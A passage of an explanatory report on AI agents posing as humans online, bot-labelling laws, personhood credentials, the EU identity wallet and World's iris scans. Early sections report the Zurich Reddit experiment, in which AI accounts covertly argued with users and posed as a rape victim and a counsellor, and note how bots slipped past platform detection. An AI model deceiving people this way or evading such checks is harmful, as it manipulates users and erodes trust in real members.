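| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

The personal details made no clear difference, since the first two results are almost the same. The gap between AI and human comments is much larger, but the team did not randomly assign posts to receive AI or human replies. The human figure averages all direct replies, including careless ones, while the AI figure covers only tournament winners. The draft also compares the AI with individual members who had written at least 30 comments in a year, and the version with personal details did better than about 99% of them. That is stronger evidence that its comments were unusually effective.

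The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it excluded posts that were later deleted. If people who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the reported rates are too high. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. Those figures must include comments outside the main analysis, so the lower rate does not contradict the draft.

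In some comments, the AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' statement in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). A made-up personal history can persuade people in a way that an honest member's argument cannot, so the figures measure the effect of both argument and false testimony. A delta also doesn't show whether the person who awarded it still held the new opinion a week later.

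### How the experiment came to light

The forum's moderators did not catch the team. As the study had planned, the researchers wrote to them in March 2025 and admitted breaking the rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify this and that earlier disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer and told members in late April.

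The university's position changed as criticism grew. Its ethics commission first told the moderators that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. A university spokesperson told 404 Media, in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had earlier called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and given the team non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The draft, however, states that the committee had approved the study.

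According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users but had not opened a formal investigation. She first had to decide whether to investigate the university or individuals.

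Reddit banned all the accounts and announced legal demands against the university and the team. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Neither the university nor the moderators would name the researchers.

These consequences came from an employer, a platform and public criticism, and none required a bot law. SB 1001 probably would not have applied even if everyone involved had been in California, because the accounts sold nothing and the experiment was not about an election. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), a moderator cited Reddit's own rule against misleading impersonation instead. The team also had a reputation to protect and had planned to disclose what it had done, which gave it reasons to come forward that an anonymous operator lacks.

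### What platforms catch

Reddit's software did better than the forum's members. Ho (2025) reports that Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of the team's 34 accounts (62%) within two weeks, hiding their posts from other people. The other 13 wrote about 1,700 comments. The team therefore needed only about 2.6 accounts for each one that stayed active, which is a small expense at the prices vendors charge for phone verifications.

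Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain if it could detect the accounts. According to the moderators' statement, Reddit had already removed some of the accounts but 13 were still active, which partly answers the question. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the fake accounts but had not known about the experiment. Reddit seems to have caught individual accounts without noticing that they were connected. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit has since refined its automated detection.

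An earlier test gave platforms an easier task. In summer 2024 Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Bot Policies*, tried to run a bot on each of eight platforms. They created the accounts by hand, then let a program log in and publish a post generated by OpenAI's models, usually just the word "test". All eight eventually let a post through and left it up until the end of July:

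- Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth succeeded. Threads, which depends on Instagram accounts, also asked for a phone number.
- TikTok set repeated CAPTCHAs, which the researchers reduced by waiting an hour or two between logins.
- X and LinkedIn took no action, although the bot broke their rules on automation.
- Mastodon's moderators did not flag the account, although the researchers had left unticked the box that identifies a bot.
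- Reddit had no rule to enforce, because the bot posted in a private forum that the researchers had made for it.

The results show that a patient person could get a bot onto any of these sites in 2024. They are little evidence of whether a bot could hold conversations there for months, because these bots contacted nobody and posted only the word "test", which no software could recognise as AI writing. The researchers suspect that Meta suspended accounts because of frequent logins, not content. The Zurich accounts were more exposed to detection because they argued with strangers in public, yet more than a third of them were not caught.

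Meta estimated that it acted against 1.4 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2024 and that about 3% of the accounts remaining at any time were fake, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). On a network of 3 billion accounts, 3% would be 90 million. Meta can count only the fakes it can recognise, so both figures may be missing AI agents that pass as people.

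Removing an account also does not identify its operator. Reddit stopped 21 of the Zurich accounts without learning who ran them, so even good detection leaves the second factor in the expected penalty close to zero.

### Whether people can tell

The Zurich draft says that members of r/changemyview never raised the possibility that AI had written the comments, but some may have had doubts and kept quiet. In their announcement, the moderators had to reassure members that discussing the fake accounts would not break the forum's Rule 3, which suggests that the rule normally discourages such accusations.

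In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) showed 1,095 people two discussion threads with five replies each and asked them to pick out the replies written by bots. The participants knew that both bots and humans had taken part, but they correctly judged whether a reply came from a bot or a human only 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

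The score may understate how well people can tell bots from humans. The threads came from an earlier experiment in which human participants played assigned characters from descriptions written like the bots' instructions. This probably made the humans sound more like bots than they would on an ordinary forum. Respondents also spent a median of about six minutes on the whole survey, while Dana might have been reading another member's posts for years.

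But those bots ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. VICE's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit* mentions a March 2025 study in which GPT-4.5 convinced people they were talking to a human 73% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, and people probably haven't gotten better at spotting them as quickly. A law that relies on readers to report hidden bots will therefore miss many of them and produce complaints about real people.

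### What a label changes

Bots can still persuade people when their operators disclose them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes experiments in which people discussed candidates or a ballot measure with a chatbot they knew was an AI. The chatbots had more success with people who opposed a candidate than with existing supporters. Opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure moved by ten points or more on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

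A label might even help in some cases. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes research at Stanford's business school suggesting that people may find an argument more credible from an AI when they would have ignored it from a human opponent. But participants in Radivojevic and Chou's experiment felt less comfortable reading replies they believed came from bots, whether or not they were right.

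These findings do not isolate the effect of a label, which would require showing people the same message with and without one. The voter experiments had no group that thought the chatbot was human, and the Zurich experiment had no labelled accounts. Their results can't be compared directly either, because the voter experiments measured movement on a scale and the Zurich experiment counted deltas. The voter experiments do show that disclosure is unlikely to prevent AI persuasion. A label is better suited to letting people decide whether they want to talk to an AI, a choice the members of r/changemyview did not have.

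Labels may also affect how people judge accounts without them. Suppose a forum has 100 active accounts, 20 of which are bots. A reader who knows this but cannot tell them apart should assume any account has a 20% chance of being a bot. If 15 of the bots adopt labels, only 5 of the 85 unlabelled accounts are bots, or about 6%, so the reader can trust the average unlabelled account more. But the five hidden bots benefit from that trust too, and a reader who assumed that every bot obeyed the law would take all five for humans. These five probably include the bots with the most to gain from deception.

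The California committee expects labels to have a more useful effect. It concedes that bad actors would probably not disclose their bots, but argues that labels on other bots would teach people how common bots are and make them more vigilant. Both effects could occur in different readers. But vigilance helps little if people cannot tell which accounts to suspect, and the participants who scored 42% had already been warned.

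Suspicion also harms real members. After the Zurich experiment became public, Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Real abuse survivors who post there may now face doubts that the experiment's fake survivor didn't face.

### Companies that obey anyway

The strongest defence of a rarely enforced bot law is that it still influences companies. A bank's chatbot appears on the bank's own website, so the authorities know whom to fine, and an employee or customer could expose a false claim that it was human. Sampson and Van Eecke write in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that SB 1001 has generally been interpreted as covering any customer-service bot. A company that accepts this reading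 will add a label even if a prosecutor would struggle to prove it intended to deceive anyone.

One case can also affect many companies. Melissa Holyoak, the other commissioner who dissented over Rytr, warned that businesses watch settlements and may change their conduct for fear of future enforcement. She was criticising a case she considered weak, but a sound one would influence just as many companies, and California has not yet produced one.

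California bans "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices, so a prosecutor could argue that a company that broke SB 1001 had also broken this broader law. That might make up for the missing penalty in SB 1001. However, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, undisclosed bots may lead to claims under state laws on unfair or deceptive practices even where no law specifically requires disclosure. If California's broader law already covers a deceptive sales bot, SB 1001 adds less than it seems to, and its main effect is to make it harder to argue that hiding a bot is acceptable.

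It is hard to tell how much of companies' disclosure is due to the law. The California committee calls transparency the industry standard for chatbots, and noted in 2025 that Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama identified themselves as AI before use. Companies may do this because customers dislike being fooled. They may also do it because a label costs almost nothing, while a fine under the EU's AI Act could be large.

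## Who is excluded, who is watched and who controls the credential

Every approach except labeling bots requires honest users to prove something, and each excludes or exposes some of them in a different way.

| Approach | Who may fail despite being honest | What others may learn | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | People without valid documents | A name, and often an address or a face | The state, the checking company or the site |
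| Personhood credential based on documents | People without valid documents | Little at the site, but the issuer sees the document | The issuer |
| Personhood credential based on a body scan | People whom the scanner misreads or who live far from one | Little at the site, but the issuer needs some lasting record of the body | The issuer |
| Vouching | People who know few members | Who knows whom | The network |
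| Device and conduct checks | Owners of old devices, users of screen readers or shared connections | How someone types and browses | The site and, for some checks, the device maker |
| Bot label | Nobody | Possibly the name of an agent's owner | Nobody |

### People whom a check turns away

The World Bank estimated from 2021 and 2022 data that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Many were children whose births nobody had registered. Relatively few of these people would try to join an online forum, because those without documents are also less likely to be online. But people in rich countries can also have missing or out-of-date documents. EFF mentions undocumented immigrants and homeless people, and adds that others lack valid papers for mundane reasons.

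Biometrics can help people without identity documents, but they also fail to recognise some people. India's Aadhaar system links a 12-digit number to each resident's fingerprints and irises, and many shops that distribute subsidised grain check a customer's fingerprint against the central record. In 2018 the head of the authority that runs Aadhaar told India's Supreme Court that about 12% of authentications for government services failed. People with worn fingerprints, such as manual workers, tend to fail repeatedly, so retrying helps less than it would if failures were random. In that case, three attempts would reduce the rate to about 0.2%.

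In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar measured how an identity check affected welfare recipients in the Indian state of Jharkhand, randomising which areas got it first. The average recipient lost little, but people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number with the programme received about 10% less. The check by itself did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing.

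Most personhood systems scan the body once, at enrolment, while Aadhaar can require a match every time someone collects food. Personhood systems would become more like Aadhaar if platforms adopted repeated face checks to make rented credentials more expensive. If a weekly check wrongly rejected 1% of a platform's 100,000 honest members, 1,000 of them would be locked out or disputing the result with support staff each week.

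Vouching requires no papers or scans, but it favours the well connected. In a 2021 poll by the Survey Center on American Life, 12% of Americans reported having no close friends, and about half had three or fewer. Suppose one person in ten has joined a vouching network and a newcomer needs two members to vouch for them. Someone who could ask 20 acquaintances would have a 61% chance of finding at least two members among them, while someone who could ask only three people would have about a 3% chance. This calculation assumes members are spread at random, but in practice they cluster, which raises the chances for people whose social circles include many members and lowers them for everyone else.

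### What an issuer can see and do

People who get a credential depend on whoever issued it. In August 2026 EFF argued that zero-knowledge proofs would not make age checks safe, and most of its argument also applies to personhood credentials. Someone has to issue each user's token, and EFF warns that this issuer could track every use of it and that an authoritarian government could press the issuer to cut someone off. If enough services required the token, that person would lose access to most of the internet. EFF also cites an open letter in which more than 400 security researchers concluded that age checks would do more harm than good, even if designed with privacy in mind.

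Iain Corby, executive director of the age-verification industry's trade association, replied that EFF was blaming the underlying technology for the faults of badly built systems. A well-designed system can keep the issuer from learning where people present their proofs, and keep services from linking separate uses. The mathematics also doesn't require a single issuer. Corby wants outside auditors to certify systems against international standards, so that users don't have to rely on providers' claims. His members sell age checks, but he is right about what the technology can do. For example, Dana's issuer takes no part when she logs in to the gardening forum, so it has nothing to record.

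Tracking can return when a site checks whether a credential is still valid, as with the delegation token for Dana's assistant. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU institutions on privacy, raises the same problem in its comments on the EU's identity wallet (EDPS, 2026) and recommends credentials that work once or expire quickly.

Withdrawal is harder to prevent by design. If Dana's issuer kept no record of which key is hers, it cannot single her out while her credential is valid. But when the credential expires, she has to return to the issuer, which can refuse her a new one. Short-lived credentials therefore make Dana harder to track but give the issuer more opportunities to turn her away. Unlinkability answers the first half of EFF's objection but does little about the second.

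### The fight over the EU wallet

Europeans argued about these points for much of 2026 in relation to the EU's digital identity wallet, an optional phone app that will hold documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records. Member states were supposed to offer it by 24 December 2026. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) cites Latvian official Gatis Ozols as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

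The loudest dispute was over the Commission's February proposal to add a portrait to the data that every user's wallet must contain. The EDPS objected that software could extract a biometric template from the picture, and that the draft didn't justify making the portrait compulsory. It recommended making the portrait optional, or deleting it unless the Commission specified when services could use it and how they would prevent abuse.

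A portrait helps against impersonation because it lets a service compare the person in front of the camera with the person to whom the state issued the credential. This would catch someone using a relative's phone, for example. But it also gives the service a government-signed image of the user's face, which the user can never change.

epicenter.works' *The Law Cannot Fix What Technology Has Broken* (2026), an account by an Austrian digital rights group, lists ten member states that opposed a compulsory portrait, among them Germany, Italy and Spain. The Commission withdrew its proposal before a vote planned for 6 May, and governments voted on a compromise on 18 June. The final rule of 15 July, which appears in Polish as European Commission's *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1731* (2026), includes the portrait from 11 August 2028 but allows each state to let its citizens refuse.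 If they do, the field stays blank.

The rule also requires wallets to warn users when a service requests the portrait, and to obtain a specific confirmation before sending it. Users can disclose each item separately, so a bookshop that needs only Dana's age should not receive her portrait. This is less alarming than what epicenter.works feared before the vote in *Five problems the Commission must fix in the EU Wallet*. But epicenter.works' *Rejoinder* (2026), a letter to the Commission, argues that consent is not always free when a large service provider is asking. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet biometric compromise draws privacy concerns* adds that no country has to offer the right to refuse, so some citizens may have a portrait in their wallet even if they don't want one.

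Pseudonyms matter more for an ordinary forum. EU law lets people use the wallet under a pseudonym wherever no law requires their real name. According to epicenter.works, the drafts reduced this to a right to log in under a pseudonym. Under those drafts, the forum could still ask for Dana's name after she logged in, and her wallet could not offer the pseudonym instead. The group also complained of too little technical detail on pseudonyms, and counted the issue among its defeats in June.

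It did win on what campaigners call over-asking. A company that wants data from wallets has to register what it will request and why. A registration certificate lets the wallet check each request against that entry and detect when the company asks for more. Earlier drafts made the certificates optional, so a company could have registered in a country that did not issue them. Governments insisted that they be mandatory, but wallets do not have to check them until August 2028. If the first wallets arrive in early 2027, people may use them for more than a year without that protection.

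The underlying EU law prohibits the wallet's technical framework from allowing anyone to track or link a user's transactions without permission. A draft implementing rule required methods of revoking credentials to "hinder" linking. epicenter.works objects to that word, arguing that a determined company can overcome a hindrance and that an implementing rule cannot lower the standard set by the law it implements.

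Better cryptography is available in BBS signatures, which let a phone produce a different-looking proof each time it uses the same credential. EDPS welcomed a technical standard that permits these signatures, but the standard does not oblige anyone to use them. EDPS's *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025) notes that anonymous credentials are an old idea that few systems have adopted.

### How a number outgrew its purpose

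EDPS also worries about the "personal administrative number", an optional item in the wallet that is unique to each user of a given provider. Because the number is unique, services could use it by default to recognise people and to link everything else they know about them. EDPS wants states to specify when a service may use it.

The US Social Security number shows what can happen without such limits. The government began issuing the numbers in 1936 to record workers' earnings for their pensions. In 1943 President Roosevelt directed other federal agencies to use the same number when they needed a new system for identifying people, and the tax authority adopted it in the early 1960s. From 1946 the cards carried the words "not for identification". The government dropped that line from new cards in 1972, but by then banks, employers and universities had good reason to ignore it, because the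 number was already on people's records and using it cost less than creating another.

Many companies then began to treat knowing the number as proof of identity, even though thousands of clerks and databases had it. The attack on Polymarket's customers in July 2026 exploited a later version of the same mistake.

Site-specific pseudonyms like Dana's remove the feature that made this spread so easy, because no two sites share a number. But they don't stop sites from demanding proof for more activities. Sites that first require a credential for opening an account could later require it for reading, and could still keep their promise never to learn Dana's name.

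### The end of the UK scheme

The UK's Labour government announced a national digital ID in September 2025 and initially planned to make it compulsory for proving the right to work. Incoming prime minister Andy Burnham decided to scrap it, according to a Reuters report of 19 July 2026 published by FBC News (*Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme*). A cross-party committee of MPs had called the scheme a "fiasco".

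The Institute for Government, a think tank, blames the scheme's collapse on a secretive and rushed process. The scheme had no budget and at first hardly any staff, and ministers added a public consultation at the end instead of using one to understand people's concerns. The collapse is therefore evidence of how a scheme can lose public support, but it provides little evidence about whether the technology would have protected privacy.

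Dropping the UK's national digital ID did not end the demand for digital proof. *Managing digital identity*, a report by the UK's National Audit Office, found that people still face fragmented systems for proving who they are and what they are entitled to. Biometric Update's *The UK national digital ID is dead* reports that officials are still building a separate government wallet for digital documents. The Institute for Government expects employers to check the right to work through digital IDs from private companies. Opponents of a state scheme may therefore get several commercial ones, limited by contracts and data protection law rather than by a dedicated act of Parliament.

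### Orders against World

World, the best-known private issuer, has faced regulators or courts in Germany, Spain, Kenya and Thailand. The German case is the most revealing because it concerns the check for duplicates, which is needed to enforce any limit of one credential per person.

World has its European subsidiary in Bavaria, where the data protection authority, BayLDA, began investigating in spring 2023. In a press release of 19 December 2024, BayLDA (2024) explained that a new procedure based on iris images carried fundamental risks for people's data. In its decision, BayLDA (2025) reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes, the strings of digits that World's software calculates from pictures of the eye, as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024.

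BayLDA ordered the foundation to erase the codes it had collected through its European business up to 13 December 2024, obtain explicit consent for any further comparisons, and give users a way to have their data erased. The foundation had to stop comparing newcomers with stored codes until it met the last two requirements. If it ignored every order, it would owe €440,000 in penalty payments, and BayLDA reserved the right to add fines. The deadlines start only when the decision becomes final, so an appeal would postpone them.

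By then World had stopped keeping whole codes. From May 2024 it split each one between separate computers. Suppose one digit of Dana's code is 7. Computer A receives a random 4 and computer B receives 3, which add up to 7. Neither share reveals the digit. Later somebody enrols with a code that has a 9 in the same place, and A receives 5 and B receives 4. Each computer subtracts its old share from its new one and gets 1. Adding the two results shows that the digits differ by 2, though neither computer has held the 7 or the 9. Real systems use a more elaborate calculation that reveals less, but they too can detect that an eye has been enrolled before without reassembling its code.

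The foundation argued that its iris codes were not personal data even before the split, because it did not link them to a name or a World ID and no outsider had the camera or algorithm needed to recreate them. It also denied using the codes to identify anyone in the legal sense, saying they established that an applicant was a new person without showing who that person was.

BayLDA did not accept that splitting the codes took them outside the law, since it issued the same orders for the shares. This seems the better view. The shares are kept so that Dana can be recognised if she comes back, and they would be useless for that if nothing in them related to her. But the foundation warned that letting users withdraw consent and erase their codes would defeat the purpose of World ID, and this is a real difficulty. If Dana erases her code, the system can no longer recognise her eyes, and she can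 enrol again with a fresh secret and no bans. An issuer that relies on passports faces a similar conflict when someone asks it to delete a passport number, but a leaked passport number is much easier to replace than an iris.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, acted earlier, ordering World in March 2024 to stop collecting data for up to three months. Close to 400,000 people in Spain had enrolled by then. The AEPD cited complaints that World had scanned minors, had not made clear that it was collecting biometric data, and would not let people withdraw their consent. Tools for Humanity asked a court to lift the order at once, but the court refused, finding that the public interest in data protection outweighed the company's mainly financial interest (Audiencia Nacional, 2024). The AEPD later announced that World had agreed to halt its activity in Spain (*Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in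 Spain*).

In January 2026 Tools for Humanity wrote to the AEPD that it planned to return, with a new site in Barcelona. The company said it had published the orb's hardware design, given users custody of their own biometric data and introduced a new form of split computation that "anonymizes data once it leaves the Orb". Spanish users would receive benefits such as subscriptions instead of cryptocurrency.

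The regulator responded on 13 February with a formal warning. PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* points out that this is neither a fine nor a finding that the company broke the law. AEPD (2026) reasons that a code made from the iris to check that someone is new appears to fit the legal definition of biometric data, whatever the company calls it. It also doubts that users fully control data they can reach only through the company's app. The company's impact assessment had not settled whether the scan was necessary and proportionate, including whether a method without biometrics would work equally well.

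In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the companies behind World to delete the biometric data they had collected in the country, because they had not carried out an adequate impact assessment and had induced people to consent by offering cryptocurrency. The companies had seven days to delete it, under the data commissioner's supervision. Around 350,000 Kenyans had reportedly enrolled before the government suspended the project in 2023. Thailand's data protection committee also objected to the exchange of iris scans for tokens. In November 2025, it ordered World's local operator to stop collecting scans and delete the data of about 1.2 million people.

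Most of these grounds concern how World recruited people and what it told them. A company can fix that with clearer notices, age checks and an end to payments, and World's plans for Spain partly do so. These changes will not resolve the conflict between a right to erasure and a system that has to keep a record of everyone it has enrolled.

### What people say they would accept

People seem to distinguish sharply between uses of a credential. In a survey by DiResta and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75% of respondents would use one for finance or medicine, but only about 25% would for social media. The gap is more informative than either figure, because answers about a product most people have never seen depend heavily on how the question describes it and who would issue it. Banks and clinics already ask for identification, and a private credential would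 reveal less to them than a passport does, whereas on a social network it would be a new requirement.

Impersonation by AI agents is most visible on social networks. If only a quarter of a network's human members had credentials, a filter that checked for them could not distinguish the other three quarters from bots. The network could then make the credential optional, which would leave it unclear whether most accounts were human, or require it and risk losing most of its users.

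### Private credentials or passports

Defenders of personhood credentials reply that the alternative may be worse. Adler and colleagues consider strict identity checks too intrusive for many purposes. If services have no option between puzzle tests and strict identity checks, they will ask for passports, and every forum that does so becomes another place where thieves can steal passport data. On this view, critics should compare a private credential with the check a site would otherwise impose rather than with the open web of 2015.

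The record only partly supports the defenders' argument. When large sites have demanded names or documents, the law has often required it, as South Korea's real-name rule did. Reddit prefers checks that take only a touch or a glance at a phone, and asks for documents only in countries that require them. The argument is therefore strongest where legislators are about to require some kind of check, because a private credential lets them write a milder rule. It is weaker where a site is simply trying to deal with bots.

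A site may also want more information than it needs. EFF points out that in places without comprehensive privacy law, little restricts what a service can ask of someone who holds a digital ID. A forum that could accept proof of personhood might still ask for Dana's name, because a name is useful for advertising and debt collection. The cryptography lets her prove she is a person without revealing her name, but it cannot stop the forum from requiring it. The EU's registration certificates are one attempt to limit what services can ask for.

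Whoever issues the credential also gains power. DiResta calls proof of personhood "constitutional infrastructure" because it will shape who can speak and do business online. To limit that power, Adler and colleagues propose having several competing issuers. Tech Policy Press' *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* examines possible issuers, companies that offer reusable credentials and want platforms and governments to build on them. Their designs range from central verification to wallets that users hold themselves.

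Suppose one issuer drops Dana, but the forum also accepts credentials from a second issuer. If she enrols with the second issuer using a new secret, the forum will see a new pseudonym, and she will lose her old account's standing unless she can still log in some other way. She could keep her pseudonym by registering the same secret with both issuers from the start, although anyone comparing their lists of keys would see that one person was on both. Honest users might accept that, but a dishonest user would register a different secret with each issuer to get a second account.

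Adding issuers also reduces exclusion, but people turned away by one issuer are often turned away by others too. A recent refugee may have no valid passport, few local friends and an old phone. If one issuer turns away 10% of people for lack of documents and another turns away 20% for lack of acquaintances, independent failures would leave only 2% with neither credential. Because the failures tend to coincide, the share is likely to be higher. Competing issuers also protect Dana from a company's mistake or grudge much better than from a government, which can send the same order to every issuer in its territory. She would then need an issuer abroad and a forum willing to accept its credentials.

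## Whether accountability needs proof of humanity

Proof of humanity shuts out some honest people and gives issuers power over the rest. Those costs are harder to justify if services can hold accounts responsible in some other way. Accountability takes three things:

1. **A lasting identifier.** Other people can trace an act to a name, number or key that will still exist when they complain.
2. **A sanction that reaches the controller.** Whoever controls the identifier loses something they value, such as access, money or standing.
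3. **No cheap restart.** The controller cannot escape that loss by coming back under a new identifier.

Everyone could see that the MJ Rathbun account had attacked Scott Shambaugh, but its hidden operator had little at stake in the account and could have opened another.

Being human is not part of this definition. A company, a sum of money or a good record might supply all three parts, whether a person or an AI writes the posts.

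### Names, deposits and reputations

An airline's booking agent is accountable because the airline is, and the airline won't abandon its aircraft and brand to avoid paying a refund. A newly registered company also has a genuine legal name, but if it owns nothing, its owner can let it collapse and register another. Anyone relying on a company's name therefore also needs to know what the company has to lose.

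A deposit can discourage abuse without revealing who owns an account. Dana's gardening forum could ask every new account, human or software, for money that it keeps if the account breaks the rules. If a hidden advert earns $5 and the moderators catch one in four, the deposit has to exceed $20 to make advertising unprofitable. At the same detection rate, deterring a lie worth $5,000 would take a deposit of over $20,000, more than gardeners would pay. Whoever decides when to keep the money could also make mistakes or act dishonestly.

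The third substitute is a reputation worth keeping. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention an eBay buyer whose purchase had gone wrong. The seller sent him a cheque for more than the price of the item and asked him not to leave a negative comment. The owner of a program with thousands of good ratings would have the same reason to be careful. *Online Masquerade* applies the idea to speech and argues that pseudonyms can provide a reasonable degree of accountability while protecting free expression. A reputation stops protecting people when one fraud would pay more than the account could ever earn honestly.

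### Why free names make newcomers suspect

Friedman and Resnick worked out what happens when people can replace their names at no cost. In their model, a large group of people meet in random pairs, round after round. Each person either cooperates or cheats, and scores as follows:

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You cheat | 2 | 0 |

Cheating gains a point in the current round, whatever the other person does. Everyone can look up what each name has done. After each round, some people leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive.

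With permanent names, one rule is enough to keep people honest: cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round, and cooperate with everyone else. A cheater gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round if they stay. If 10% of people leave after each round, the expected loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, which is more than the 1 point gained.

When new names are free, a cheater can drop her old name and return as a newcomer. If people trust newcomers, she scores 2 in every round while honest players score 1, and soon nobody has a reason to be honest.

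The group can prevent this by making newcomers pay dues. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers have to put up with it. The dues must cost a returning cheater at least the point she gained. She has a 90% chance of still being in the game for the next round. In that round she has a 90% chance of meeting an established player, who costs her 2 points by cheating. Otherwise she meets another newcomer, and misses the extra point that an established player could have taken. If established players cheat newcomers with probability q, she expects to lose

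0.9 × q × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71q

For this to reach 1 point, q must be about 0.58, so established players have to cheat newcomers more than half the time, even though nearly all newcomers are honest. A newcomer's first round is worth about −0.05 points instead of 1. The average across the whole group falls only to about 0.95, so cooperation survives, but newcomers bear the loss.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes or a few are malicious, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than distrusting newcomers. The group might, for example, trust newcomers except after a round in which somebody cheated. But in a large group somebody cheats in nearly every round, so newcomers would almost never be trusted.

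One real example is an online support group of about 400 people for parents of premature babies. Many parents stopped posting after a scam by someone who claimed to be a 15-year-old girl. Members agreed to let a coordinator check that they really had premature babies, but the suspicion put off some newcomers.

AI agents make one common kind of dues less effective. Many forums make new members wait or write a number of harmless posts before they can do more. The model assumes that such treatment burdens every newcomer equally, but these requirements now burden people more than software. An operator can put a thousand agents through a month's probation at once, while a person has to go through it herself.

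Dues paid in money have a different problem, because a fee high enough to deter rich cheaters can keep out poor players. Friedman and Resnick consider a group in which money worth one point to a poor player is worth only a hundredth of a point to a rich one. Using the same numbers as before, an entry fee F deters a rich cheater only if 0.9 × 0.01 × F is at least 1, so the fee must be worth about 111 points to a poor player. A poor player who expects to stay for ten rounds would earn at most 10 points and so would not join.

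Friedman and Resnick prefer pseudonyms that their holders cannot replace. An intermediary gives each person one pseudonym for each "arena", such as a family of related forums, and uses blind signatures so that it doesn't learn which pseudonym belongs to whom. People can then trust newcomers from the start. The proposal closely resembles personhood credentials, which came more than 20 years later. It also has the same difficulty with competing issuers, since two intermediaries could serve one arena only if they told each other whom they had enrolled.

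In the model, the benefit comes from players being unable to abandon a name that has a bad reputation. The calculation would be the same if the players were companies or programs, as long as each had only one name.

### One actor posing as many

The cheater in that model uses one name after another. An operator of AI agents can use thousands at the same time, a problem that John Douceur of Microsoft Research had analysed for networks of computers. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), asked how computers that know each other only through messages could tell whether two names belong to different machines. Without a trusted authority, a computer can test newcomers itself or accept those for whom others vouch. Neither method is safe:

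- **Unequal machines.** Two names can prove they are separate only by doing something that one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time allowed for one. An attacker with 500 times the power of the weakest honest machine can pass as 500 machines.
- **Tests at different times.** One machine can pass each test in turn and collect any number of names.
- **Dishonest vouchers.** If five vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker who controls five accepted names can admit as many more as it likes.
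- **Uncoordinated vouchers.** If 100 honest computers run their tests at different times and any five can vouch, even a weak attacker can satisfy them five at a time, under a different name each time, and end up with 20 names.

In a system with no authority, all participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test all the names at the same time, and each name would need more participants to vouch for it than there are faulty or dishonest participants in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for large networks.

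Douceur's authority could be a company that issues certificates, the body that allocates internet addresses, or a manufacturer that puts keys in chips. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he does not explain how an authority would prevent anyone from getting two certificates. In practice, according to the survey, somebody has to check manually or in person, and the authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

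Douceur's result concerns computers, so it does not show that anyone must prove they are human, but it helps explain why designers keep returning to the human body. Each person has only one body, and it can't be in two places at once. Simultaneous pseudonym parties, where people collect a token in person, come close to meeting the first two conditions, although everyone still has to trust the organisers.

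The effort of creating online personas used to be a weaker limit on how many one person could have. Douceur quotes the researcher Judith Donath's remark that some people claim a person can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". An operator with AI agents needs much less of either. This widens the gap between the most and least powerful participants, the same gap that makes puzzle tests fail.

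The two results suggest that punishing misconduct requires an identifier that its holder can't replace without losing something valuable, such as a deposit or a reputation, while counting people requires an authority that recognises each person once. Deposits are a poor substitute for that authority because an operator who can afford 1,000 of them gets 1,000 votes.

### What a ban cannot do

Proof of humanity may also fail to provide accountability. Dana's personhood credential gives her a lasting pseudonym on the forum and lets the forum impose a ban she cannot evade, which is enough if losing access is sufficient punishment. But suppose a rival firm pays her $5,000 to accuse a nursery of selling diseased plants, and the nursery loses $40,000 in sales. The forum can ban her, but she may decide the $5,000 is worth it. The nursery cannot sue her unless somebody stored a link between her pseudonym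 and her name, as a system like CanDID could.

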